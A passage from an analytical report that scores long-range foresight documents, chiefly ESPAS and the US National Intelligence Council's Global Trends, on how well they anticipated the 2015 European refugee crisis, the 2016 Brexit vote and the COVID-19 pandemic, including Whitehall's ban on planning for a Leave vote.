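The institute focused mainly on how the economic slump would affect migration. It wrote that with jobs scarce in Europe and North America, migrants might go home for good and Europeans might start to leave. It cited Spain as "again in danger of becoming an emigration country". It thought that Western Europe would still attract people but that growing numbers would choose fast-developing countries instead. This was a sensible view in 2011, when Spaniards and Greeks were leaving to find work.

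The institute did list differences in personal security among the traditional reasons for migration. It also expected conflict, poverty and environmental damage to increase forced migration within Africa and between regions, but it wrote this about weak states in sub-Saharan Africa. Its view that "the policy choices of host countries" would matter most in determining future flows holds up very well. In August 2015 Germany stopped sending Syrians back to the countries where they had entered the EU, and in March 2016 the EU made its agreement with Turkey. Arrivals rose after the first decision and fell sharply after the second, though other causes contributed both times.

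In December 2012 the National Intelligence Council made the same assumption about why people move. In the summary of its fifth edition, it expected migration to become more global because rich and developing countries alike would be short of workers. It also asked whether instability in the Middle East and South Asia would "spill over and create global insecurity". About half a million Syrians had already fled abroad. Together, the council's two ideas could have suggested that refugees would come to Europe, but it did not make that connection in its headline findings or its list of black swans.

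### The ESPAS report of March 2015

The next EU outlook, ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030*, had the best chance of all the long-range reports of anticipating the crisis. ESPAS published it on 25 March 2015, when about 10,000 people a month were arriving by sea. It drew on the institute's report and three later studies, and it addressed the new leaders of the EU institutions, who had taken office a few months earlier.

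The clearest warning is on page 69 of the 82-page ESPAS report. ESPAS wrote that the regions next to the EU held more refugees than at any time since the Second World War, that the world's humanitarian system showed signs of reaching breaking point, and that "new waves of migrants to Europe should be expected". It gave no number or date for these waves and said the timing would depend on "political developments". On the next page, it wrote that immigration pressure from the south, including refugees, might well increase in the short term.

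Other passages describe parts of the background correctly. ESPAS listed Syria first among the civil wars near Europe, described large refugee populations as a source of instability in Jordan and Lebanon, and named Libya as the main departure point on the route to Italy. It presented Turkey, which sheltered more Syrians than any other country, as a regional power and a growing economy, but not as a host of refugees or a place from which they might leave for Europe.

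In its most alarming sentence, ESPAS warned of "a very large increase in migration, with potential dramatic consequences". It thought war, hunger, climate change or failing states could cause this, and it worried most about the collapse of a "pivotal state" in the Middle East. The only country it called pivotal was Egypt, which did not collapse. Millions of people were leaving Syria, where the state had already lost control of much of the country. ESPAS was right that state failure could cause mass migration, but it treated this as a future possibility when it was already happening.

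Over the longer term, however, ESPAS expected migration from poor to rich countries to decline and migration between developing countries to grow. Families in North Africa were having fewer children, so fewer young people would need to leave, and the Gulf states, coastal China and the big cities of Africa and South-East Asia would compete for those who did. It concluded that total numbers might not fall "but Western Europe should be relatively less affected". This doesn't contradict its warning, since pressure can rise for a few years and then ease, but an official who read both passages could reasonably have decided that the problem would ease without any action. The forecast runs to 2030, and so far it looks doubtful because the EU again received more than a million asylum applications in 2023.

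ESPAS also gave the subject little weight. In its summary, under a heading on inequality, it wrote that migration from the south was likely to increase "over the coming decades". It listed four events that could change everything for the worse: a financial crisis, a pandemic, an energy crisis and a conflict in the Asia-Pacific region. A longer list of seven game-changers in the body of the report also omits a refugee crisis. On migration policy, ESPAS suggested recognising foreign qualifications, linking universities with companies and setting up a European programme for highly qualified workers. These measures did not address mass arrivals like those on the Greek island of Lesbos, where about half a million people landed in 2015.

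ESPAS anticipated the politics better. It expected populism and middle-class resentment to make governments less willing to accept immigrants, even though ageing economies would need them. That happened across much of Europe, and in Britain the 2016 campaign to leave the EU emphasised immigration.

### What the agencies reported

An alert that 850,000 people were about to cross from Turkey would be expected to come from early-warning work, which three agencies did, rather than from long-range reports.

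Frontex, the EU's border agency, analyses figures from national border police and reports the results to them and to the European Commission. It also publishes an annual risk analysis. It counted 72,000 illegal border crossings in 2012, 107,000 in 2013 and about 283,000 in 2014, a record. In March 2015 its director, Fabrice Leggeri, told the Italian news agency ANSA that between 500,000 and a million people were ready to leave Libya. Landings in Italy fell that year, so his warning was wrong about the route, although his numbers look close to the year's total. A government that acted on it would have sent ships to the sea between Libya and Sicily, and large numbers of people would still have arrived in Greece.

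The European Asylum Support Office in Malta, the EU's asylum agency, ran an early-warning system on monthly data from member states. In the first quarter of 2015, Eurostat recorded about 49,000 first-time applicants from Kosovo, a quarter of the total, compared with about 29,000 from Syria. Kosovo was at peace, and Germany and Austria rejected nearly all the Kosovars' applications. Interior ministries therefore had good reason that spring to think their problem was Balkan migrants with weak claims, and that the answer was to decide cases quickly and fly people home.

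UNHCR had the strongest evidence, because it was registering the refugees. It counted a million Syrian refugees in March 2013, two million that September, three million in August 2014 and four million in July 2015. It asked wealthy countries to take in 30,000 Syrians by the end of 2014 and another 100,000 over the following two years. It also said repeatedly that donors were not paying for the camps and food. In 2015 the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, cut the rations of Syrians in Jordan and Lebanon for lack of money. On 1 July 2015 UNHCR reported that 137,000 people had crossed the Mediterranean in the first six months of the year, 83 percent more than in the same months of 2014, and that crossings usually increased in the second half of the year.

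Governments had the information, most of it public, but several things kept them from acting on it. Under the EU's Dublin rules, the country where an asylum seeker first enters is normally responsible for the claim, so Germany, Poland and Denmark had little reason to prepare for people landing in Greece. Italy ran a naval rescue operation, Mare Nostrum, for a year at about €9 million a month and asked its partners to share the burden. When Italy ended the operation in late 2014, Frontex replaced it with a smaller one on about a third of the budget.

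In 2013 ministers added an early-warning clause to the Dublin rules. It let the Commission ask a country whose asylum system was under strain to draw up a plan, with help from the EU's asylum agency. The Commission never used it. Greece's system had been failing for years, and European courts had already ruled that other states should not return people there. The weakness was widely known, and a formal warning would have raised the awkward question of who should pay to repair it.

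When governments did act, they were responding to a disaster. About 800 people died when a boat sank off Libya in April 2015. EU leaders met within days and tripled the funds for patrols at sea. In September ministers outvoted the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia to expand a plan for moving asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece. This brought the number the EU had promised to move to 160,000, but it had moved only 272 by the end of the year.

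### How far off migration forecasts usually are

The agencies expected arrivals to rise but underestimated the increase. In February 2015, Germany's asylum office forecast 300,000 applications for the year. It raised the forecast to 450,000 in May, and the interior minister raised it to 800,000 in August. UNHCR said on 8 September that it was planning for 400,000 sea arrivals that year, although some 366,000 people had already landed. Three weeks later it raised the figure to 700,000.

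| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UNHCR, June 2013 | 3.45 million Syrian refugees abroad by the end of 2013 | About 2.3 million |
| German asylum office, February 2015 | 300,000 applications in Germany in 2015 | 477,000, with about 890,000 people arriving |
| German interior minister, August 2015 | 800,000 arrivals in Germany in 2015 | About 890,000 |
| UNHCR, September 2015 | 400,000 arrivals by sea in 2015 | Just over 1 million |

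The first forecast was 50% too high, and the last, made with less than four months to go, was too low by a factor of two and a half. The German minister's forecast was close, but it came in August, when the crowds were already at the border. The size of the error also depends on what is counted. The February forecast was more than a third too low for applications and two thirds too low for people.

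These forecasts come from the worst moments, so they probably exaggerate the usual error. But ordinary migration is hard to forecast too. In *The impact of EU enlargement on migration flows* (2003), a study for the British Home Office, Christian Dustmann and colleagues estimated that net migration to Britain from the countries about to join the EU would be 5,000 to 13,000 people a year. The actual figure was several times higher. The economists had assumed that Germany would open its labour market at the same time, but Germany kept its restrictions, and many Poles went to Britain instead. In *Evaluation of existing migration forecasting methods and models* (2015), George Disney and colleagues at the University of Southampton tested the main statistical methods against past British data. No method did well for every kind of migration, and asylum was among the hardest to forecast, because the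 numbers jump when a war starts or a government changes its rules.

Extending the trend in EU asylum applications would have underestimated the 2015 total. Applications grew by 29 percent in 2013 and 45 percent in 2014. Another 45 percent rise would have brought the total to about 910,000 in 2015, but the actual figure was 1.32 million.

### Foreseen but ignored?

One common account of the 2015 crisis is that everybody could see it coming and governments looked away. Another is that governments had nothing to act on because nobody had said when it would come or how big it would be.

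The first account is right about the direction of the trend. From 2013 on, anyone who read UNHCR's figures could see that millions of Syrians were living in poor conditions near Europe and that the numbers reaching Europe were rising. Even the ESPAS report, which said little about migration, expected more of it. But people who say the crisis was foreseen usually make a stronger claim, that somebody predicted a mass movement through Turkey and Greece in 2015. The best-known figure from that spring concerned Libya, not that route.

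The second account is right about scale and timing, but governments can prepare without a forecast. British planners write a reasonable worst case for a pandemic without predicting the next one, and the same method was available here. At the end of 2014 about 3.7 million registered Syrian refugees were living in neighbouring countries. A planner could have worked out in an afternoon that if one in ten moved on within a year, that would have meant 370,000 people. One in seven would have meant about 530,000, which is close to the number of Syrians who did arrive by sea in 2015. Nobody could have known which fraction was right, but either figure was far beyond what Greece could receive.

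The warnings were good enough to justify reserve housing, more asylum officers and more money for the refugees' host countries, but not precise enough for a minister to know how many beds to order or where to put them. Governments failed mostly by not taking the steps the warnings justified. They underfunded the appeals for Syrians abroad and left Greece's asylum system broken, despite having two years of clear figures.

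### The score

| Report | Score on the 2015 crisis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2011 | Not scored | Its subject was environmental change |
| EU Institute for Security Studies, 2012 | Miss, on its summary and its passage on migration | Expected the slump to weaken migration to Europe and possibly reverse it |
| National Intelligence Council, 2012 | Miss, on its headline findings | Treated migration as a matter of labour demand |
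| ESPAS, 2015 | Partial hit | Named new waves of migrants and refugees, but gave no scale, the wrong route and little weight |

The ESPAS forecast counts as a weak partial hit. Sea arrivals had more than tripled in 2014, so a March 2015 forecast of "new waves" was unlikely to be wrong. The same sentence in the 2012 report would have deserved much more credit.

It is not known how widely the ESPAS report was used. The Government Office for Science published an action plan in which organisations in Britain and abroad set out how they would use its own study, but that study was about environmental change. Noonan (2016) drew on ESPAS's work in *Migration and the EU*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, to argue that managing migration by foresight works better than crisis management. The briefing came out in May 2016, two months after the EU's agreement with Turkey.

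## The Brexit vote of 2016

On 23 June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union by 51.89 percent to 48.11, a margin of about 1.3 million votes. David Cameron, the prime minister, had campaigned to stay and announced his resignation the next morning. On 31 January 2020 Britain became the first member state to leave.

Unlike the other shocks, the referendum was scheduled in advance. Cameron promised in January 2013 that if his party won the next general election, it would hold a referendum by the end of 2017. It won in May 2015, Parliament passed the referendum law that December, and Cameron announced the date in February 2016. Article 50 of the EU's treaty, which sets out how a member withdraws, had been in force since December 2009. Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, had set a small precedent by voting in 1982 to leave the EU's predecessor. From 2013 on, foresight writers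 had more information to work with than in any of the other six cases.

### The long-range reports

The National Intelligence Council published the fifth edition of *Global Trends* in December 2012, six weeks before Cameron promised a referendum. One of the eight black swans it listed was the collapse of the euro or the EU. The scenario began with a disorderly Greek exit from the euro, which the council thought could do eight times as much damage as the failure of Lehman Brothers and start a wider crisis over the EU's future.

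That was the main fear in 2012, when Greece held two elections in six weeks and investors were betting on its departure, but Greece kept the euro. Britain, which did leave the EU, had never adopted the currency. It left because of a vote, not a banking panic, and the other 27 members stayed together. There were fainter signs of a British exit in 2012. In October 2011, 81 Conservative members of parliament had defied Cameron to vote for a referendum, and the word "Brexit" dates from May 2012. An official who took the council's black swan seriously would have prepared the banks for a panic, and that preparation proved useful in June 2016, but the official would have had no reason to hire trade negotiators.

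ESPAS came much closer to anticipating the vote. It published its outlook in March 2015, six weeks before the election that would decide whether Britain held a referendum. In the summary, it wrote that the main risks to the EU's future were "internal" and that the EU had to rebuild its citizens' trust. It thought that anti-establishment feeling might rise further and that a lack of trust could endanger political and social cohesion. It also considered it essential to keep enough cohesion between countries inside and outside the euro. Relations between these two groups became one of the four subjects that Cameron renegotiated with other EU leaders before the vote.

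ESPAS described the mood well, but its summary doesn't connect that mood to a country leaving the EU. None of its four negative game-changers was a member's departure, and one of its five positive ones was "a renewed European Union". Its proposals on trust were clearer priorities, openness and better communication. Officials in Brussels could have adopted them all without considering what a departing member would owe, what would happen to the three million citizens of other EU countries living in Britain, or who would check goods at the Irish border.

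The National Intelligence Council published its next edition in January 2017, seven months after the vote. It listed the rise of "populist anti-establishment politics" among recent shocks, alongside the Arab uprisings and the 2008 financial crisis. This does not count as foresight because the vote had already happened.

### Whitehall's scanners before the vote

British officials were closest to the event, and they had just rebuilt their scanning system. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, had commissioned a review of horizon scanning from Sir Jon Day, then chairman of the committee that assesses secret intelligence for ministers. Day delivered it at the end of 2012, and the government accepted all its recommendations (Chambers, 2013, *New structure to help plan for long term*). *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation*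 (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016) summarised the problems that Day and a similar Australasian review had found. Scanning fitted badly with decision-makers' timetables and priorities, officials struggled to keep an open mind about uncertain futures, and little was done to evaluate the results usefully.

Under the new system, Heywood chaired a group of senior officials who commissioned work from the departments because the group had no researchers of its own. In *Civil servants have built a telescope*, an editorial for the magazine *Civil Service World*, Ross (2013) considered this much better than any earlier system but doubted that ministers would listen. He thought it unlikely that a government warned by its own scanners in 2005 of a coming credit crunch would have confronted the banks and a public used to borrowing. His example assumes that the scanners could have given that warning.

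The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was harsher in May 2014. Its chairman, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for government views" because civil servants filled all the new bodies, according to *Select committee attacks 'flawed' horizon-scanning programme* (Chambers, 2014). The committee also criticised poor planning and a lack of ministerial oversight. Miller complained in a press release on Wired-Gov that the government's experienced Foresight Unit had only a marginal role.

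In its reply, the government pointed out that officials had merged the Cabinet Office's scanning staff with a team from the Government Office for Science two months before the committee reported (Cabinet Office, *Introduction to the Horizon Scanning Programme team*, 2014). In *Horizon scanning* (2014), a Cabinet Office post about the reply, officials promised to publish more, and that December they released papers from the programme's first year. The Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) lists subjects including the supply of resources, emerging economies, new technologies and the social attitudes of young people. Officials had consulted outside experts on these papers, so "echo chamber" was a little unfair. But all four subjects were unlikely to embarrass a minister.

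The Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) gives the best picture of the system shortly before the vote. The article, written for civil servants, came out on 25 January 2016, a month after the referendum became law. It says that every department did some form of horizon scanning, and that current work covered jobs, public trust in institutions, the railways and the use of machine intelligence in government decisions. More than 100 officials had recently spent two days with outside experts looking at the future of productivity.

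The article also describes two techniques that would have suited the referendum. Driver analysis sorts the forces behind change by how important and how uncertain they are, and few things in 2016 were both more important and more uncertain than the referendum. In "windtunnelling", officials test a policy against several possible futures to find out which assumptions it depends on. Nearly every British policy on farming, fishing, trade and policing depended on EU membership. The article ends by asking civil servants what was coming up for them in 2016 and which parts of it were fixed or uncertain, but it does not mention the referendum.

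Part of the explanation is that Day defines scanning as concerned with what lies beyond the parliamentary term, and the Parliament elected in 2015 was due to sit until 2020. Planning for a vote in 2016 was therefore ordinary contingency planning, which means working out in advance what to do if an event happens, and the government had forbidden it.

### The ban on planning

Outside the Treasury, departments had done no formal planning for a vote to leave. Two weeks after the vote, Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, told MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee that this was "not an oversight" (*Foreign Policy Developments July 2016*, 2016). Ministers had discussed the question before the campaign began and concluded that planning would be inappropriate. Hammond said that if departments had studied the consequences of leaving and the work had leaked, people would have seen it as "an unwarranted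 intervention" in the campaign.

The fear of a leak was reasonable. Leave campaigners already accused the government of scaremongering, and a leaked list of dangers would have looked like more of it. Aqui (2019) notes in *Officials were ready for Brexit in the past* that a leaked plan might also have seemed to legitimise the claims of those who wanted to leave, since it would have suggested that the government thought leaving was feasible. Ministers who expected leaving to do lasting harm could believe that better preparation did not justify even a small increase in the chance of leaving.

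But the government was already intervening heavily. It spent £9.3 million on a leaflet to every household that argued for staying, and a month before the vote the Treasury announced on the front page of its website that leaving would cause a recession. So ministers were willing to publish official work on the consequences of leaving when it helped their side. Civil servants also prepare for a change of government before every general election, and the committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, pointed out that this work never leaks. Sir Simon McDonald, the top official at the Foreign Office, replied that an election may bring in a new government, whereas everyone knew that this one would stay until 2020, though Cameron had left office by the middle of July.

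Ministers also argued that planning was impossible. Hammond said the outcome depended on 27 other countries. Oliver Letwin, the minister who had to begin the work after the vote, told the Foreign Affairs Committee (*Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World*, 2016) that nobody could have imposed a negotiating strategy on a new prime minister. This is true of the strategy, but not of the work Letwin said his team was doing in its first weeks. It was finding people with the right skills, collecting facts about the tariffs and other barriers each industry might face, and writing papers setting out options without recommending any. The business department had about 43 people working on trade policy, because the EU had long negotiated trade deals for all its members, and officials could have counted them a year earlier. Letwin also said the cost of moving and hiring staff was too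 small for anyone to set a budget.

In a judgement published on 20 July 2016, the Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that the decision not to instruct the main departments to plan "amounted to gross negligence" (quoted in Foster's *Brexit*, 2016). The committee thought the decision had added to uncertainty at home and abroad and made the new government's task much harder. Blunt and Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Commons committee that later examined the referendum, had both campaigned to leave, so they had a political interest in blaming Cameron. But their committees also included members who had wanted to stay, and a joint parliamentary committee on national security reached a similar view.

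By contrast, Harold Wilson's government planned for withdrawal before the 1975 referendum on whether to stay in the European Community. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017) calls the programme "fairly intensive". It covered how long withdrawal would take, its cost, tariffs and payments to farmers. Officials expected a loss of political influence, economic damage and worse relations with Ireland. They drafted a statement for Parliament reaffirming Britain's membership of NATO, in case allies thought Britain would leave that too. Patrick Nairne, one of the officials in charge, worried that any honest plan would look biased towards staying. His colleagues responded by starting from the exit date that anti-Market ministers wanted, 1 January 1976, and setting out how it might conflict with getting acceptable terms.

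Two thirds of voters chose to stay, so nobody knows whether the 1975 plan would have worked. Aqui adds that research on whether planning improves results is mixed. Better planning in 2016 might not have produced a better deal, since the hardest questions were political and a new prime minister could have ignored the plans. It would at least have raised some of those questions with ministers earlier. Officials had identified relations with Ireland as a problem in 1975, and in 2019 the withdrawal agreement failed in Parliament three times over the Irish border.

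### What the polls said, and what the Bank did

Ministers could not have dismissed a Leave vote as too unlikely to consider. An average of the final polls put Remain ahead by 52 to 48, and two of the last polls had Leave in front. A year earlier, polls had shown the two main parties level before a general election that the Conservatives won by more than six points. If errors in the polled lead are normally distributed with a standard deviation of six points, a side that trails by four has about a 25 percent chance of winning.

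Betting markets gave a similar figure. The odds implied a chance of Leave that mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent during the campaign, was about 25 percent on the eve of the vote, and fell to around 10 percent as the polls closed. Bookmakers said afterwards that most bets had been on Leave but most of the money had been on Remain, so the odds may have reflected the opinions of a few wealthy gamblers. A forecast of 25 percent for Leave would have a Brier score of 0.56, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, but one event cannot show that 25 percent was wrong.

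The exact probability of a Leave vote hardly matters for planning. The government plans continuously for a new pandemic, though its current risk register puts the chance at no more than 25 percent over five years. A Leave vote was about as likely, could only come on a known date, and would affect almost every department.

In March 2016 the Bank of England announced three extra auctions at which banks could borrow cash in the weeks around the referendum. Later that month its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, called the referendum the most significant near-term domestic risk to financial stability. This early warning had a named event, a date and a responsible body. When the result became clear, the pound fell overnight from about $1.50 to $1.32, its lowest level since 1985. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, said on television that morning that the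 Bank was ready to lend more than £250 billion. Share prices fell sharply, but markets stayed open and no bank failed. Letwin and Heywood both credited the planning. They were praising their own side's work, but the calm in the banking system supports them.

The Bank could prepare openly partly because a run on a bank can start within hours, which left little case for waiting. It also had legal independence and a duty to protect financial stability. Its openness still drew criticism from Jenkin, who wrote to Carney ten days before the vote to say that the law barred Carney from commenting on the campaign. Carney replied the next day, defending the Bank.

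### Events that officials may not discuss

Heywood was responsible both for horizon scanning across Whitehall and for making sure that civil servants obeyed the ban. In September 2016 he told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's hearing *Lessons Learned from the EU Referendum* that Cameron had not wanted officials to talk to the Leave campaign or work out elaborate plans. In the last 28 days before the vote, when the law barred the government from publishing material about the referendum and most ministers were campaigning, Heywood and his senior colleagues held an away-day on what they would face on 24 June. They discussed a separate trade department, which the next prime minister created in July. Heywood did not think Cameron knew about the meeting, and he would not call it contingency planning because "it was not a plan".

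So the people in charge did consider a Leave vote in private, a few weeks before it happened. When a government report omits an event, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether its writers failed to imagine the event or imagined it and left it out. The score is the same in both cases, since officials elsewhere could only prepare for what they could read. But better scanning methods would only help with a failure of imagination, not when a scanner already knows of the possibility and isn't allowed to write it down.

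The same pressure affected documents about the long term. *Lack of post-Brexit defence planning put politics over security, says committee* (Foster, 2016) reports that the government's 96-page security strategy, published at the end of 2015 to guide policy for five years, gave the referendum one paragraph. When Blunt asked Letwin why, he answered that the government's "firm intent was to remain part of the EU". By that reasoning, a strategy can cover only futures that the government wants. In Brussels, Jean-Claude Juncker, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2016 that the Commission had no plan B, because admitting to one would suggest that it seriously thought Britain might leave. The ESPAS report carried a disclaimer that it represented only its authors' views, which gave them some freedom. But a task force from the EU's own institutions oversaw the work, and a chapter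 on how a member might leave would have made headlines during a British election campaign.

Academics at The UK in a Changing Europe, a research network, told MPs that the restrictions on campaigning had made the government too nervous about any sign of preparation. The rules covered only the last four weeks before the vote, so they cannot fully explain the lack of preparation. Heywood said Whitehall had also done "zero work" on Scottish independence before Scotland's 2014 referendum, under an even tighter instruction. He thought something in the British system makes politicians "very reluctant to put their names to two different scenarios" in an even-handed way.

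Parliament did find a way round this. The law that set up the referendum required the government to publish papers on the rights and obligations of membership and on the alternatives to it. Civil servants therefore had to study Canada's trade agreement with the EU and trade under the rules of the World Trade Organization. The government used the papers to argue for staying, but Heywood called the work behind them extremely valuable once the country had voted to leave. He told the MPs that if Parliament wanted such work done, "it lies in your hands".

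The committee went further in 2017 and recommended that civil servants prepare for both results of any future referendum and meet both campaigns. Heywood had been wary of such meetings. A political party has a leader and a manifesto, whereas a campaign has many strands and will not form a government. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, had published a list of first steps eight days before the vote, but very little of it had happened by September. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for several kinds of exit rather than none.

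### The score

Under the rule used throughout this report, the council's 2012 black swan did not name the Brexit vote. A generous marker might give it a partial hit because it described a crisis over the EU's future, but the council's example concerned the currency, and the breakup of the EU calls for different preparations from the loss of one member. ESPAS described the distrust that helped Leave to win, which would have been good background for a warning, but its summary contains no such warning.

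| Document | Score on the Brexit vote | Why |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2012 | Miss | Named the collapse of the euro or the EU, through a Greek exit from the euro |
| ESPAS, 2015 | Miss, on its summary | Described distrust of the EU but not a member leaving |
| British security strategy, 2015 | Not scored | A statement of policy, which assumed that Britain would stay |
| National Intelligence Council, 2017 | Published later | Came out seven months after the vote |

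## COVID-19: what the foresight reports had said

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause. Within six months, the new coronavirus that caused them had reached almost every country, and doctors had confirmed 10 million cases and 500,000 deaths. Governments had reported about 6.7 million deaths by the end of 2022, but that count is too low because many people died without being tested. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than in normal years.

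Efforts to stop the virus changed daily life more than the illness did. By April 2020 about half of humanity was under orders or requests to stay at home, and school closures kept about 1.5 billion children out of class. International tourist arrivals fell by almost three quarters in 2020, while world trade in goods fell by about 5 percent and more than recovered the next year. On 2 December 2020 Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

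The National Intelligence Council wrote about a pandemic in each of the four editions of *Global Trends* that it published between 2004 and 2017, and ESPAS listed one in 2015. Since none of these reports missed the risk, their scores depend on how well they described the pandemic and how much attention they gave it.

### 2004: the threat to globalisation

The National Intelligence Council discussed a pandemic on page 30 of the 2004 edition, in a box on what could derail globalisation. It believed a pandemic was the only event, apart from an improbable major war, that "could stop globalization", and that terrorist attacks could only slow globalisation. Its model was the influenza of 1918, and it expected a similar disease to do most harm in the crowded cities of Africa, South Asia and China, where health care was poor. It thought globalisation would be in danger if millions died in several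 major countries and travel and trade stopped for an extended period.

The first condition was nearly met. The WHO estimates that more than a million people died in Russia and several million in India, and the United States passed a million reported deaths in 2022. The second condition, in which the council had treated travel and trade as one thing, was only half met, because travel stopped but trade continued. Container ships can sail with small crews who never meet the customers, and people stuck at home bought more goods.

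It proved too optimistic about containment. It said that the response to SARS, the coronavirus that had killed nearly 800 people in 2003, showed that international controls were getting better at containing disease. But SARS was unusually easy to contain, because patients were most infectious when they were already very ill, and hospitals could isolate them. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms.

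The passage is one paragraph, and a hurried reader would have come away with the opposite message. The council listed globalisation as "largely irreversible" among its relative certainties in the table at the front. In the executive summary, it named war and depression as past causes of globalisation's reversal but did not mention disease.

### 2008: the most detailed description

Four years later the council gave the subject a page of its own. The council imagined a "novel, highly transmissible, and virulent human respiratory illness" with no adequate treatment or vaccine. It considered bird flu the most likely cause, but added that the SARS coronavirus could also develop into such an illness. The virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related to the SARS coronavirus.

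The council expected the disease to appear first where people live close together and close to animals, "such as many areas of China and Southeast Asia". Poor monitoring would delay its discovery, and weeks might pass before laboratories confirmed what it was. Governments would limit international travel, but travellers with mild symptoms or none would carry the disease to other continents. New waves would follow every few months.

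Almost all of this happened. The United States barred most travellers from China in early February 2020, but the virus was already spreading in the United States, and more infections arrived from Europe. The council had imagined a delay in China because the government could not detect the outbreak, and did not consider that officials might be reluctant to discuss it. Chinese laboratories identified the virus within about two weeks of the first alert, but police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues, and officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people. Its origin is still disputed. Most virologists think it came from animals, while some intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident.

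The council's death figures were much too high. In what it called the worst case, a third of the world would fall ill and hundreds of millions would die, including tens of millions of Americans. Even 200 million deaths would have been about 3 percent of the world's population in 2008, while the WHO's estimate of 15 million deaths is about 0.2 percent of the population in 2020. The council noted that the death rate would depend on the pathogen, but it gave no milder case.

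It also forecast more conflict, within countries and across borders, as governments struggled to control people fleeing infection or looking for supplies. India came closest to this in March 2020, when millions of migrant workers left the cities after a lockdown put them out of work. Elsewhere most people stayed where they were. Governments quarrelled over masks and vaccines, and crowds protested against restrictions, but no war resulted.

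The pandemic box appeared late in the report, on page 75, in a chapter on conflict. It was one of 28 boxes the National Intelligence Council printed in that edition, and it had the same standing as those on higher education and anti-Americanism.

### 2012: first on the list

In its 2012 edition, the National Intelligence Council moved the subject to the front, listing a severe pandemic first among the black swans in the executive summary, although it did not rank them. The council wrote that nobody could predict which pathogen would be next, or where. It said the most disruptive would be a new respiratory pathogen that spread easily and killed or incapacitated more than 1 percent of its victims. Such an outbreak could leave millions suffering and dying "in every corner of the world in less than six months".

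The short description very closely matches what happened. In rich countries with many old people, COVID-19 before vaccines killed somewhat under 1 percent of the people it infected and hospitalized several times as many. It took about three months to reach most of the world.

A full-page box on page 13 explained that growing numbers of people and livestock, and the clearing of jungle, were bringing humans into contact with unfamiliar animal viruses, such as the bat coronavirus behind SARS. The council doubted that progress in vaccines and treatments would keep up, and wrote that "this is not a hypothetical threat".

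A pandemic also appears in the darkest of the edition's four scenarios, "Stalled Engines", which the council wrote as a memo inside a fictional multinational company. A virus breaks out in Southeast Asia. Airlines cancel flights, ships stop, and governments shut down Twitter, which they blame for spreading panic. Rich countries isolate themselves and send no help to many of the worst-hit places. Tens of millions die, and the young are especially vulnerable. Afterwards, governments in Asia and Africa seize foreign companies that had stopped work during the outbreak.

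The details are fictional, but they indicate what the council found plausible. It imagined that border controls would protect the United States and that South America would suffer less than other regions. In fact, the United States reported more deaths than any other country, Brazil came second, and Peru had one of the highest death rates in the world. About three quarters of the Americans who died were 65 or older. Closed borders did protect New Zealand and Taiwan, islands that closed early and traced the cases that got in. The council was more accurate in imagining that rich countries would abandon poor ones. At the end of 2021, when many Europeans were getting their third dose of vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first.

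### 2015 and 2017: less attention

In its 2015 summary, ESPAS listed a pandemic as one of four negative game-changers but did not describe the kind of disease or the damage it might do. An Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa was then coming to an end, so most readers would already have known of the risk.

A January 2017 report by the National Intelligence Council came closest to the pandemic's actual date. In its "Islands" scenario, an economist looking back from about 2028 lists nine causes of two decades of slow growth. The last is that the "global pandemic of 2023 dramatically reduced global travel", which slowed trade and lowered productivity. The economist also says that fear of disease outbreaks had helped to turn many countries inward.

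Luck could easily explain why the predicted year was only three years off. The story is told from 2028 about events after publication, so its pandemic had to fall between 2018 and 2028. Six of those eleven years, 2018 to 2023, are within three years of 2020.

Elsewhere in the main text, the council gave infectious disease one short paragraph. It warned that weak health systems would make outbreaks harder to detect and manage, then said that heart disease, diabetes and other illnesses that do not spread between people would far outpace infections. This forecast was right for most years but gave little help in preparing for the 2020 pandemic.

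| | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Like the 1918 influenza | Respiratory; bird flu likeliest, SARS possible | New and respiratory, probably from animals | Not given | Coronavirus related to SARS |
| Origin | Not given | Crowded areas such as parts of China and Southeast Asia | Unpredictable; Southeast Asia in the scenario | Not given | Wuhan, China |
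| Spread | Rapid | By travellers without symptoms, in waves | Worldwide in under six months | Not given | Worldwide in about three months, in waves |
| Deaths | Possibly millions in several countries | Hundreds of millions at worst | Millions; tens of millions in the scenario | Not given | About 15 million in two years |
| Borders and trade | Travel and trade halt | Travel limits fail | Flights and shipping stop | Less travel, slower trade | Travel collapsed; trade dipped and recovered |
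| Conflict | Not given | Tension over movement and supplies | Rich countries abandon poor ones | Countries turn inward | Disputes over supplies, protests, no war |

### What the passages leave out

None of these passages mentions governments ordering healthy people to stay at home for weeks or months. The only restrictions the council imagined were closed borders and cancelled flights. The omission is forgivable, because specialists had not planned for lockdowns either. In its October 2019 guidance on influenza, the WHO advised against quarantining even people exposed to an infected person. Three months later China closed off Wuhan, and by the end of March most of Europe was also in lockdown.

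The omission of school closures is harder to excuse, because American cities had closed schools in 1918. In 2007 the government's public health agency had also advised closing them for up to 12 weeks in a severe pandemic. The council's most detailed description of a pandemic, published a year later, did not mention children or the parents who would have to stop work to look after them.

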